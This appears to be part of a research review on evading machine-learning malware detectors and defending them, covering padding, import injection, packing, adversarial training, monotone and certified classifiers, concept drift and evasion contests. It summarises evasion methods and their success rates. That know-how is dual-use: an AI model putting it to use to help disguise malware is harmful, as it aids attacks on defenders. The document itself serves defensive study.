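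A later program, MAB-Malware, tries each kind of edit, then favours those that have worked. Once a file gets past the detector, the program undoes the edits one by one and keeps only those needed for evasion. Its reported success rates against public detectors were 74% to 97%.

In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), Demetrio and colleagues presented GAMMA, a program that copies pieces of harmless programs into a malicious one. It chooses the pieces with a genetic algorithm, a search that combines and varies the best attempts so far. GAMMA can penalise large additions, but it still tends to make files larger. In one of Košťál and Jureček's collections, it increased file size by more than 1,000% on average.

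Sometimes a much smaller addition is enough. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the imported functions of 3,799 programs, then added functions to the malware's import lists without removing any. They chose functions typical of a particular kind of legitimate software, such as office tools, much as a good word attack adds words typical of legitimate email to spam. With 20 added functions, the share of malware the detector caught fell from 87.5% to 30%. Randomly chosen functions worked less well at every number they tried.

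### Attack rates in 2026

Košťál and Jureček ran five attack programs, one of them in two configurations, on two collections of real malware and kept the best result for each file. Once the files were modified, EMBER missed 98.4% of the 18,750 it had originally detected in one collection and 92.2% of the 25,204 in the other.

These rates overstate what an attacker could achieve against a current detector. EMBER was out of date and caught only 42.1% of the first collection before the attacks. EMBER2024, a successor with newer training files and additional features, caught 97.6% of the same files, and the attack programs had relatively little success against it. The leading antivirus products also caught most of the altered files. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered programs still worked, although they noted that such tools sometimes produce faulty programs.

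Disguises also tend to work only on the detector they were made to fool. One of the five programs, AMG, had evaded EMBER 53.8% of the time in its developers' tests, but only 11.4% of those disguises also worked on MalConv. In Košťál and Jureček's first collection, the changes caused EMBER to detect 3,001 malicious files that it had previously missed. Nearly all of these files had been altered by a program that targeted a different detector.

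### Packing

Malware authors were disguising programs long before they faced machine-learning detectors. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores the program in memory when it starts. A static detector then examines the routine and a block of apparently random data, which hides most of the code and text that would have identified the malware.

Attackers use padding to outweigh incriminating features and packing to hide them. Packing can hide even conserved features, because the malware needs those only once it is running. Dynamic analysis can still detect what the program does after it unpacks itself. Defenders cannot block every packed file, because legitimate developers also use packers to make their programs smaller or harder to copy.

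In the Gym-malware tests, packing with a free tool was the most consistently effective edit. MalwareTotal, a newer attack program that can pack files as well as add content, got 98.7% of files past EMBER in its developers' tests. MAB-Malware and GAMMA, which don't pack files, got 76.5% and 74.3% past it. MalwareTotal can also make a wider range of other edits, so packing may not account for the whole difference.

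Most tests of defences leave out packing. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 30 detectors, used only unpacked malware in its attacks because further edits can corrupt packed files. Robustness scores from such tests don't show how well a detector would handle packing, a disguise that malware authors use widely.

### Adversarial training

Developers can train classifiers on files altered by these attack programs, a defence called adversarial training. A survey of the field, *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), found that effective defences often require the defender to know which changes the attacker can make, and that adversarial training is only as good as the defender's ability to find the strongest attack. It found no theoretical evidence that training on some altered files protects against others.

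Adversarial training is also slow because the developer has to attack many files. Ponte and colleagues left it out of EXE-Bench for this reason. In the earlier work they cite, which includes a 2023 study by Lucas and colleagues, the fastest method took 5.7 days to go through fewer than 300,000 files three times, and the slowest took months. Retraining EMBER's decision trees takes about four minutes once the software has measured the files. Lucas and colleagues trained neural networks on raw bytes, which explains part of the gap.

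Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, tested whether one round of such training is enough. They described the contest as a two-level problem, much as Brückner had done for spam:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ L( f_θ(x + δ*(θ)), y )

Here f_θ is the detector with settings θ, L measures its error on a file x with true label y, and n is the number of training files. The term δ*(θ) is the set of edits that work best against that detector while keeping the malware functional, so every change to θ also changes the attack.

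The researchers approximated the solution by repeatedly attacking the detector with MAB-Malware, adding the successful disguises to the training data labelled as malicious, and retraining the detector. They kept all the earlier disguises, as the guarantee for Li, Vorobeychik and Chen's retraining loop requires. They used a separate detector for each of three malware families. Each was a random forest using EMBER's features, built from 250 malicious and 250 harmless files. The table shows how often MAB-Malware succeeded on new files.

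| Malware family | No defence | One round of training | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

One round nearly solved the problem for Mokes but barely helped with DCRat, because the attacker found other edits that worked. MAB-Malware produced 155 successful DCRat disguises in each of three rounds, and then none. For Strab, the numbers were 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1, so a sharp drop in one round did not mean the detector was safe. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall, and for Strab it rose from 90% to 98%.

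This is good evidence that a defender should keep attacking a detector after retraining it, but the experiment was small. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malicious files per family. Jurečková and colleagues report that the defence raised the number of queries per successful attack on Strab from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure seems to come from the one file that still evaded detection. About 50 harmless files are also too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%. Most importantly, MAB-Malware generated the attacks for both training and testing. PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues retrained on one attack program often failed against another, and the same could happen here.

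For training on altered malware to work, the malware must also be labelled correctly. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware labelled "harmless" to a detector's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the share of altered malware that evaded the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

### Monotone classifiers

Monotone classifiers, in which nothing in a file counts in its favour, don't need examples of attacks.

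Suppose a simple detector blocks programs that score 3 or more. It adds 2 points each for importing a function for encrypting files and for containing a suspicious network address. It subtracts 1.5 points for text typical of a commercial installer and 1 point for common window and menu functions. The monotone version keeps the two positive weights and sets the negative ones to zero.

| Program | Ordinary detector | Monotone detector |
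|---|---|---|
| Malware with both suspicious features | 4.0, blocked | 4, blocked |
| The same malware with installer text and menu functions added | 1.5, passed | 4, blocked |
| The original malware with its network address disguised | 2.0, passed | 2, passed |
| Honest backup program with all four features | 1.5, passed | 4, blocked |

The monotone detector defeats the attack in the second row no matter how much the attacker adds. It fails in the third row because the attacker has removed a feature that counted against the program. Rewriting the malware to encrypt files with its own code, instead of importing a function, removes the same 2 points. Such changes also occur in practice. He, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems*, report that recent attacks have broken function-call features that many defences relied on.

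In the last row, the ordinary detector passes the backup program because of its benign features, but the monotone detector must ignore those features and wrongly flags the program. The detector's owner can either accept this false positive or raise the threshold above 4, which would also let the malware through.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured this loss in detection performance on Android apps. Incer and colleagues, who proposed monotone decision trees for malware detection in 2018, had put it at roughly a 13% drop in detection rate. Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives F1 scores (also called F-measures) out of 100.

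| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network with a fixed list of features | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Herzog and colleagues' network | 48.1 | 38.4 |

An attacker who knew the detectors completely and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each app got at least 96% of the detected malware past every ordinary version. No attack got past a monotone version.

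In proportion, the monotone version of their own network, MalSets, loses the least. Its F1 score is about 20% lower than the ordinary version's, compared with drops of 23% to 65% for the other types. Herzog and colleagues attribute this partly to how MalSets combines evidence. The network turns each feature of an app, such as a permission or a function name, into a list of numbers. At each position in the list, it keeps the largest number that any feature produced, and it adds up these maxima using weights that can't be negative. An added feature may raise a maximum but can't lower one, so

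f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S)

where f is the score, S is the app's set of features and o is whatever the attacker adds. MalSets also uses a general text model to interpret names that never occurred in its training data. Such names made up 85% of the distinct ones in the test period, and a detector with a fixed list can't see them.

The guarantee covers any number of additions by any attacker, but it does not cover removals or rewriting, or prevent poisoning. It would also apply to only some of EMBER's features. Additions can only lengthen a program's list of imports, but EMBER also records each byte value's share of the file. Adding content lowers some of those shares, so an attacker could still use them to reduce the score.

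Herzog and colleagues also tested whether ordinary retraining could make up for the lack of a guarantee. An attacker altered every malicious app, and each month the researchers retrained the detector with the correct labels for the 400 apps it had classified with the least confidence. Retraining cut the attack's success against their best ordinary detector from about 97% to 25%, but it didn't help the linear detector at all. The best ordinary detector's F1 score still fell from 48.1 to 36.7, and to 30.3 when the attacker kept altering each app until the detector's confidence was too high for the app to be selected for labeling. MalSets stayed at 38.4 throughout. It therefore has a fairly small advantage even when every malware author attacks the detector, and it scores well below the best ordinary detector when none do.

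### Certified detectors

Another group of defences works by voting. These defences come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that an attacker cannot change the verdict on a given file by making only small changes to it.

In randomised smoothing, the detector makes many copies of a file, deletes or blanks out random bytes in each, classifies every copy and takes the majority verdict. A small change to the file affects few of the copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. With random deletion, a certificate guarantees that the verdict won't change under any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes up to a limit calculated for each file. The guarantee holds only with high probability because the copies are random.

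A related method cuts the file into chunks, classifies each one separately, and takes a majority vote. Suppose a malicious file has 12 chunks, of which nine are classified as malicious and three as harmless. An attacker who completely rewrites two chunks can shift the vote only to 7–5, so changes confined to two chunks can't alter the verdict. But if the attacker adds ten chunks copied from harmless software, the vote may become 9–13, and the file passes.

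Unlike monotonicity, these certificates cover removals and rewrites as well as additions, but they hold only for small changes, and Windows places almost no limit on how much an attacker can change. They also apply only to malware that the detector caught before it was modified. In 2025, He and colleagues still considered certified defences for malware exploratory.

### Thirty detectors under the same attacks

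The EXE-Bench comparison included 24 certified detectors, five ordinary neural networks and EMBER's decision trees. Ponte and colleagues trained them all on the same set of about 600,000 files, then ran three attacks starting from 5,000 malicious programs. One attack rewrote the unused part of the header, another inserted content before the first section, and the third was GAMMA. Each attack could query a detector up to 500 times per file.

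They measured how much malware each detector still caught as the attacks changed more bytes. The robustness score is the area under that curve, scaled so that 1 means the detector caught all the malware at every attack size. The table shows some of the results, with times calculated from the speed scores that Ponte and colleagues published.

| Detector | F1, unaltered files | Robustness | Seconds per file |
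|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER's decision trees | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| MalConv with random deletion | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| MalConv with fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Network reading the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| The same with random deletion | 0.98 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| The same with fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.01 |

EMBER's trees matched MalConv on unaltered files and were far more robust. Raff and colleagues had hoped for the opposite when they let a network find its own features. People who understood the Windows format had chosen EMBER's features, and Ponte and colleagues credit that knowledge for the trees' robustness. The trees also gave the best results on files from later years.

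The certified versions of both networks in the table were less robust than the ordinary versions. The attacks, some of which injected megabytes of harmless content, went far beyond what the certificates covered. Ponte and colleagues suspect that voting made the networks less robust to these attacks, because many of the chunks or samples then contained only harmless code. The comparison favoured the certified detectors, because they were tested only on files altered to fool other detectors. Attacking them directly would have taken too long. The researchers also couldn't set the certified detectors' false positive rate at 1%, as they did for the others, because changing the threshold would have interfered with the certificates. Calculating the certificates for random deletion would have required about 4,000 copies of each file, which was too many for the researchers to process.

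The network that reads only the first 100 KB probably gets some of its robustness from that limit, since much of the injected content lay beyond it. An attacker who knew about the limit could inject content within it instead.

Differences between the tests help explain why EMBER's trees had a robustness score of 0.80 in EXE-Bench while Košťál and Jureček reported a 98.4% success rate against EMBER. Košťál and Jureček's attackers could make more kinds of edit, including packing, and needed only one of several programs to succeed. Their detector was also less strict than the one in EXE-Bench, because they used a threshold meant to keep false positives below 0.1%. None of the EXE-Bench attacks added imported functions, the change that worked so well for Dautartas and colleagues. The EXE-Bench score measures resistance to three attacks and is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker with other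 options.

### Detectors in layers

Commercial antivirus products don't rely on a single classifier. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built OBELISK to study how several layers work together. The first layer contains a list of known harmless files and 236 signatures, byte patterns that analysts have found in known malware. The next layer uses decision trees with EMBER's features. The last layer runs the program in an emulator that imitates Windows, and a neural network classifies the program using the resulting report.

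In the standard version, the last layer examines every file that the earlier layers have not blocked or recognised as harmless. This takes at least four seconds per file on average, mostly because of the emulator. The faster versions skip the emulator when the decision trees are confident. If p is the trees' estimate of the probability that a file is malicious, then

- p ≤ δ: the file passes at once
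- p ≥ 1 − δ: the system blocks it at once
- otherwise, it goes to the emulator

Ponte and colleagues tested 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037, in each of three versions, plus the standard system, for a total of 37 configurations. The configuration that trained fastest used the highest δ and still caught about 96% of malware, with about 1% false positives.

They then attacked the configurations with GAMMA and with padding, starting from 700 malicious files. They considered four attackers. One knew nothing about the system and practised on a public EMBER detector. Another had the signatures, a third had the decision trees, and the last had both. More of the altered files got through as the attacker's knowledge increased.

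The standard system was the most robust against almost all the attackers. In the fast versions, attackers could avoid the emulator by lowering a file's p below δ. A high δ also left the last layer with little training data, because it trained only on files the trees could not classify confidently. At the highest δ, its training set shrank from 67,611 reports to 3,373, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. An intermediate δ of about 0.003 worked better, and even the least robust of the three versions then caught, on average, more than 90% as many altered files as the standard system.

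The signatures, though old and simple, stopped about 75% of attacks on the standard system when the attackers didn't have them. This was partly because some of the harmless software that the attackers copied into the malware happened to match a signature. When attackers had the signatures and avoided such matches, the figure fell to about 25%. Much of the protection therefore depended on the signatures staying secret, which may not last because many antivirus products store them on the user's computer.

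These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The attackers could not test their files on the complete system, and none tried to fool the emulator, a task for which Ponte and colleagues found no suitable public tools. Even the attacks that the system caught slowed it down, because the added content took longer to measure and more files went to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could exploit this to overload the system.

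## Studies over time: how fast detectors decay and what retraining restores

Most of the laboratory attacks targeted a detector that researchers had just trained. A detector in use also has to cope with concept drift as it gets older. Studies over time measure how quickly its performance falls, how much of it retraining restores, and how many files people have to label for the retraining.

### Testing in order of time

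Researchers train a detector on files from up to a certain date and test it separately on each later month's files. In the simplest version, they never update the detector. In others, they label some of each month's files, retrain the detector, and test it on the following month's files. They count the labels they used as well as the errors, because labelling malware takes skilled work.

Many earlier experiments mixed old and new programs in both the training and test sets. In ten-fold cross-validation, a standard method, researchers shuffle the collection, cut it into ten parts, and test a detector on each part after training it on the other nine. Malware comes in families of programs that share code, so after shuffling, the training set contains members of nearly every family, but a real defender has no examples of families that have yet to appear.

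Suppose a detector catches 95% of the malware from families it has trained on and 40% from new ones. Half of the malware from July to December belongs to families that did not exist before July. If researchers train the detector on files from January to June and test it on the rest of the year, it catches 67.5% of the malware. If they shuffle the year's files before splitting them into training and test sets, the detector trains on every family and appears to catch 95%.

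### Spam as a changing stream

Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" Spam Filtering*, argued that researchers had covered only part of the problem by treating spam filtering as the classification of a fixed set of texts. In one archive from 2002, spam arrived at a rate of 146 messages a week, give or take 55. Using these figures and counts of his own legitimate mail, Fawcett estimated that the weekly share of spam ranged from 67% to 99%. In another person's mail, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month. The prior in naive Bayes, which is the overall probability that a message is spam, therefore has no single correct value. A filter that performs better than another when 80% of the mail is spam may perform worse when 40% is.

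The subjects of spam changed too. Fawcett marked the weeks in which a word occurred more than four times and its frequency was significantly different from its average for the year. Words such as "free" and "click" kept coming back, while "nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged in one week of spring, and "christmas" peaked late in the year. A filter has to cope with permanent, seasonal and brief patterns at once.

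Some kinds of spam also declined for reasons other than filtering. The Nigerian money scam fell off quickly after the people responsible were arrested, though others copied the idea. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, but it soon subsided. A few months later, most of the words peculiar to that campaign were no longer useful to a filter.

Disguises changed differently, because spammers devised each one in response to filters. Early spam had predictable subject lines, which simple rules could block. When filters began to look for suspicious words in the body, spammers broke up the words with stray punctuation or with formatting code that readers never saw. Some filters then removed these additions before analyzing the text and counted them as evidence of spam, much as POPFile did. Fawcett gave the order of these changes but not their dates,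 so his account does not show how long a trick stayed in use once filters could detect it.

He expected filter developers to spend less effort on learning algorithms and more on ways of finding new features automatically. He also suggested hiding a filter's methods or deceiving spammers about them. His only suggestion that involved retraining in the narrow sense was to update filters faster than spammers could adapt.

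### Two years of Android apps

*TESSERACT* (2018), by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, set the method for studying how malware detectors decay. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, which they judged to be close to the real proportion. They tested two well-known detectors: DREBIN, a linear classifier that checks for features such as permissions and network addresses, and MaMaDroid, a random forest based on how an app's functions call one another.

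The table gives their F1 scores.

| How the researchers split the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled dates | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third row shows a less obvious mistake. If the malicious apps are older than the harmless ones, a detector can tell them apart by age, for instance by checking whether they use a recently introduced Android function.

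Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test. Every training file must be older than every test file, the harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from the same dates, and the proportion of malware in the test data must match the proportion in actual use. Breaking the third rule can hide decay almost completely. When 90% of both the training and the test apps were malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even though the training apps were older than the test apps.

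To compare detectors over a whole period, they averaged the monthly scores as an area under a curve:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) / 2

Here fₖ is the score in month k, N is the number of months, and the sum runs over each pair of neighbouring months. A detector that scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months would have an AUT of 0.7. A neural network using DREBIN's features had the best AUT over the two years, 0.64, although DREBIN itself did better in the first few months. MaMaDroid had the highest score in the original publications.

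The researchers then measured how much of the detector's lost performance retraining restored. They used active learning: each month they labelled the apps whose classifications were least certain and added them to the training data.

| New apps labelled | Labels over two years | DREBIN (AUT) | MaMaDroid (AUT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
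| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave DREBIN more than half the improvement that labelling all of them did. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% of the apps (709) takes about nine days, and labelling all 71,988 takes almost 900, which is longer than the test period. Even with every label, neither detector regained the score it had when the dates were shuffled.

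Other remedies also had drawbacks. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, its AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53 without any new labels, but its false positives rose from 274 to 4,160. They also had DREBIN set aside apps it classified with low confidence. This raised its AUT to 0.72, about as much as 709 labels did, but left more than 10,000 apps in quarantine for someone to inspect. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

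### Choosing which files to label

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Over several years, a detector they never updated missed an average of 38% of malware. If analysts can label only a few hundred files a month for retraining, choosing those files better may help more than increasing their number.

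Their own method trains a neural network to place similar apps close together. Two apps from the same malware family should end up as close as possible, two malicious apps from different families within a distance m, and a malicious app and a harmless one at least 2m apart. A new family should therefore land nearer to other malware than to harmless apps. Each month the program compares each new app with the known apps nearest to it. If these neighbours include both malicious and harmless apps, the new app is a good candidate for an analyst to label.

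The table shows the share of malware this method missed, compared with the linear detector that was usually the best of the older approaches. False positives were below 1% in every case.

| Labels per month | Linear, 2013–2018 | New method, 2013–2018 | Linear, 2020–2021 | New method, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
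| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

The improvement came partly from the new method choosing apps to label from the malware family that was causing the most misses, which the older method did not do. On the newer apps, however, raising the number of labels from 50 to 200 made no difference, and with 400 labels the detector still missed more than a fifth of the malware.

This is still narrow retraining, and people have to supply the family of each malicious app as well as the verdict. An earlier Android detector, DroidEvolver, avoided that work by training on its own verdicts. Chen, Ding and Wagner cite later research showing that errors in those verdicts quickly poisoned its training.

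### Windows files and real computers

Decay is sometimes slower. For *EMBER2024* (2025), Joyce, Zak and colleagues collected 3.2 million files over 64 weeks, most of them Windows programs. They trained decision trees on the first 52 weeks and tested them on the last 12. At a 1% false positive rate, the trees caught 94.5% of the malware, and Joyce and colleagues concluded that their features resist drift over such short periods.

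This is partly because little of the test malware was identifiably new. Only 2,709 of the 303,000 malicious test files came from families that had at least ten files in the test set and none in the training data. Joyce and colleagues tested these separately, along with 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected when they first appeared. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every malicious file above every harmless one.

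| Malware in the test | Share of test files that were malicious | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0.997 |
| New families | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Missed at first by every antivirus product | 2.0% | 0.572 |

This measure falls when malware is rarer, so part of the drop from the first row to the second is not due to new families. The third row is better evidence that some malware is harder to detect, because the score was much lower than in the second row even though malware was more common. These are also the files a defender most needs to catch, since other products have already missed them.

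A detector can fail on its first day for reasons that have little to do with age. Researchers usually use sandbox records to train and test malware detectors that rely on dynamic analysis. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested such detectors on records from customers' computers, which an antivirus company collected in 2018 from programs that its earlier checks could not classify. The table shows the share of malware the detectors caught with 1% false positives.

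| Training records | Test records | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | about 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | about 49% |

The company's earlier checks had already removed the easy cases. When Kaya and colleagues used a similar mix of difficult programs in their sandbox test, the detection rate fell from 95% to about 60%. Malware often stays idle in a sandbox, so the detectors also learned to treat a short record as a sign of malware, which doesn't hold on real computers.

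Methods designed for gradual drift helped little. Kaya and colleagues let a sandbox-trained detector decline to judge records unlike its training data. To gain about ten percentage points, it had to decline about two-thirds of the malicious records and nearly half of the harmless ones. Training on records from real computers was much more effective, but only a company with many customers can collect them. After further improvements, the best detector still caught only about 52%, and that figure may be slightly high because the researchers used the test data to choose the models' settings. Their records covered only six months, which is too short to show how fast such detectors decay.

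### What retraining does to a hardened detector

None of these studies deliberately altered malware. Two 2026 studies did, to test whether detectors also become easier to evade as they age.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) used Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven types of classifier on either a single year of data or all the data up to a given year, then tested them on later apps with and without small changes to the features. For classifiers trained on a single year, accuracy on altered apps tended to fall further below its same-year level as the gap between training and testing grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the drop in accuracy was 0.56 to 0.76, depending on the features and on whether the apps had run on an emulator or a real phone.

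Retraining had mixed effects. The table shows average accuracy for the real-phone data. Static features are an app's declared permissions and message types, and dynamic features are counts of its system calls.

| Training data | Static, unaltered | Static, altered | Dynamic, unaltered | Dynamic, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 78.2% | 77.3% |
| All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 69.3% | 66.6% |
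| Last three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 68.8% | 67.5% |

With static features, training on all earlier years raised accuracy slightly on both kinds of app. But the share of correct verdicts that the attack overturned also rose, from 18.2% to 23.6%, so robustness improved by one measure and worsened by the other. With dynamic features, retraining made the detectors worse even on unaltered apps. The researchers made all of the attack's changes in feature space and calculated them on a simple substitute model, so the results don't show how many working apps would have evaded detection.

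In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used changes that correspond to real code. Their program learns by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add to a malicious app and when to submit the app to the detector, which returns only a verdict. It got 78.8% of the malware past a range of Android detectors within 20 attempts per app. Its success rate rose with the detector's age, from 70.0% on malware from the detector's training year to 89.4% on malware from two years later and 95.4% on malware from three years later. The test included only malware that every detector caught before the attack, so the rise was not simply because older detectors miss more unmodified malware.

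They then hardened the detectors with 15 rounds of adversarial training, using their own program as the simulated attacker. Over the next three years, they updated some of the detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The F1 scores below are out of 100 and averaged over the three years. The first attacker could see the detector's scores, while the second could see only its verdicts.

| Detector | F1 | Attacks that succeeded, scores visible | Attacks that succeeded, verdicts only |
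|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, then updated monthly | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, updated monthly with new disguises | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly updates nearly doubled the F1 score but did almost nothing against deliberate evasion. Hardening made the detector more difficult to evade but did little to improve its F1 score. When McFadden and colleagues applied ordinary updates to a hardened detector, it became better at classifying new apps but much easier to evade.

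This is probably because the monthly updates contain new apps only in their original form. Suppose a new malware family appears in March. The update trains the detector to recognise it, perhaps partly by its lack of the menu and settings code that most legitimate apps have. But the training data includes no members of this family with such code pasted in. Fitting the new apps may also shift weights that had protected the detector against older disguises.

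The remedy in the last row adds a round of adversarial training on that month's malware to each update, so the detector learns from both the original and disguised forms of new malware. This kept nearly all of the accuracy and robustness.

The attackers in this test learned their methods at the start and did not adapt during the three years. In a separate test, McFadden and colleagues trained a new attacker against hardened detectors, and it succeeded 9.9% of the time. The rates below 1% in the table are therefore too optimistic for an attacker who keeps learning. The researchers did not test the monthly remedy against such an attacker.

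Attackers with new tools were an even bigger problem. In another test, the simulated attacker used for hardening had only half of the available pieces of harmless code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. Automatic hardening therefore still depends on someone noticing what new changes attackers can make and adding them to the simulation.

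### Unknown causes and late labels

Researchers can't tell why a detector's score fell over time from the fall alone. Malware authors may have changed their programs to avoid that detector, to avoid a different one, or to add a function that customers wanted. Harmless software also changes as Android adds functions and developers update their apps. McFadden and colleagues consider drift in malware to be at least partly linked to evasion. The longitudinal Android study separated natural change from evasion by treating everything already in its data as natural change and adding its own attacks, but some of the malware in that data had probably been altered to avoid detection too. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know which detectors malware authors were facing and when those detectors changed, which a collection of dated files does not record.

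A more practical problem is that defenders may not have reliable labels when they need to retrain. Most of these studies took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that its results take about a year to settle. Chen, Ding and Wagner used VirusTotal results from long after each app appeared to simulate analysts, so each month their detector received labels that a real defender might not have had. Kaya and colleagues tried to use only labels that existed when their training period ended, and found them for about 24% of the training programs from customers' computers.

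Researchers also tend to drop files on which antivirus products disagree. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one to three products had flagged, about 13% of the source collection. Kaya and colleagues found that 27.7% of the programs that reached the last line of defence on customers' computers had been flagged by one to 19 antivirus products. Many earlier studies would have excluded these programs as too doubtful.

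Late labels can introduce errors into the training data as well as delay retraining. When Joyce and colleagues rescanned the 6,315 initially undetected files at least 30 days after they first appeared, at least five products flagged each one. A defender who had relied on the first scan and retrained that week would have added these files to the training data as harmless. Košťál and Jureček's experiment with mislabelled malware shows how much damage even a few such errors can do.

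## Case reports: contests, bypassed products and malware aimed at AI analysts

A case report describes how someone got past one detector. It can prove that a weakness existed, and it may record how the vendor replied and what it fixed, which laboratory studies rarely do. It can't show how often criminals use the weakness. The reports also don't show how many attempts fail, because most of the writers had set out to beat a detector, and anyone who tried and failed had little reason to publish.

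### Evasion contests, 2019 to 2022

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition ran every year from 2019 to 2022. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* gives the rules for the first year. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and the code and settings of three detectors. They tried to change each program so that the detectors would label it harmless. The changed programs still had to work, which the organisers checked in a sandbox. Contestants earned one point for each detector that a working file evaded.

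In 2020 the organisers added a defence track, in which contestants submitted detectors for others to attack. They also kept the workings of two of the three detectors secret, and broke ties in favour of whoever had used the fewest queries.

| Year | People registered | Malware detectors | Best attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 70 | 3, with published code | 150 of 150 |
| 2020 | about 60 | 3, two of them secret | the maximum |
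| 2021 | more than 120 | 6, all from contestants | 196 of 300 |

MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, written by one of the organisers, reports that 11 people got past at least one detector in 2019. Two reached the full score within hours of each other. Contestants appended data to the files, inserted sections copied from harmless programs, or packed the files. Signature-based antivirus products still recognised most of the files with appended data, since the malicious code had not changed. Packing also caused false positives. When the organiser packed the Windows calculator, at least one machine-learning product flagged it as malware.

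Only two teams submitted a valid detector in 2020. *Against All Odds* (2020), by Erwin Quiring and colleagues, describes the winner. The detector combined several classifiers with checks for possible mismatches between a file's measured features and what the program does. It also kept a record of files submitted to it earlier, much as researchers had proposed for PDF detectors. It resisted a variety of attacks from independent attackers.

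According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin got the maximum score for evading the detectors by hiding the malicious programs in encoded form and adding unused imports. One of the three detectors was their own entry. Another contestant briefly took the lead because a bug let the contest system accept files that crashed, but he lost first place when the organisers found the bug.

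CUJO AI also scanned ten of the contest's files with the antivirus products on VirusTotal. On average, 79% of the products detected the original files, 62% detected the winners' versions, and 53% detected the originals after the organiser put them in self-extracting archives. The winners' changes therefore reduced detection less than ordinary archiving did, though ten files is a small sample and products on VirusTotal don't always behave as they do on a customer's computer.

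In 2021 the organisers accepted six detectors, each required to block fewer than 1% of the harmless files in a hidden test set. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that this was the first year nobody got a perfect malware score. In almost 90,000 submissions, attackers evaded the best detectors less than 0.2% of the time. That figure makes the detectors look stronger than they were, because it counts every failed attempt. By the end, each of the leading contestants had 25 to 32 files that got past all six detectors.

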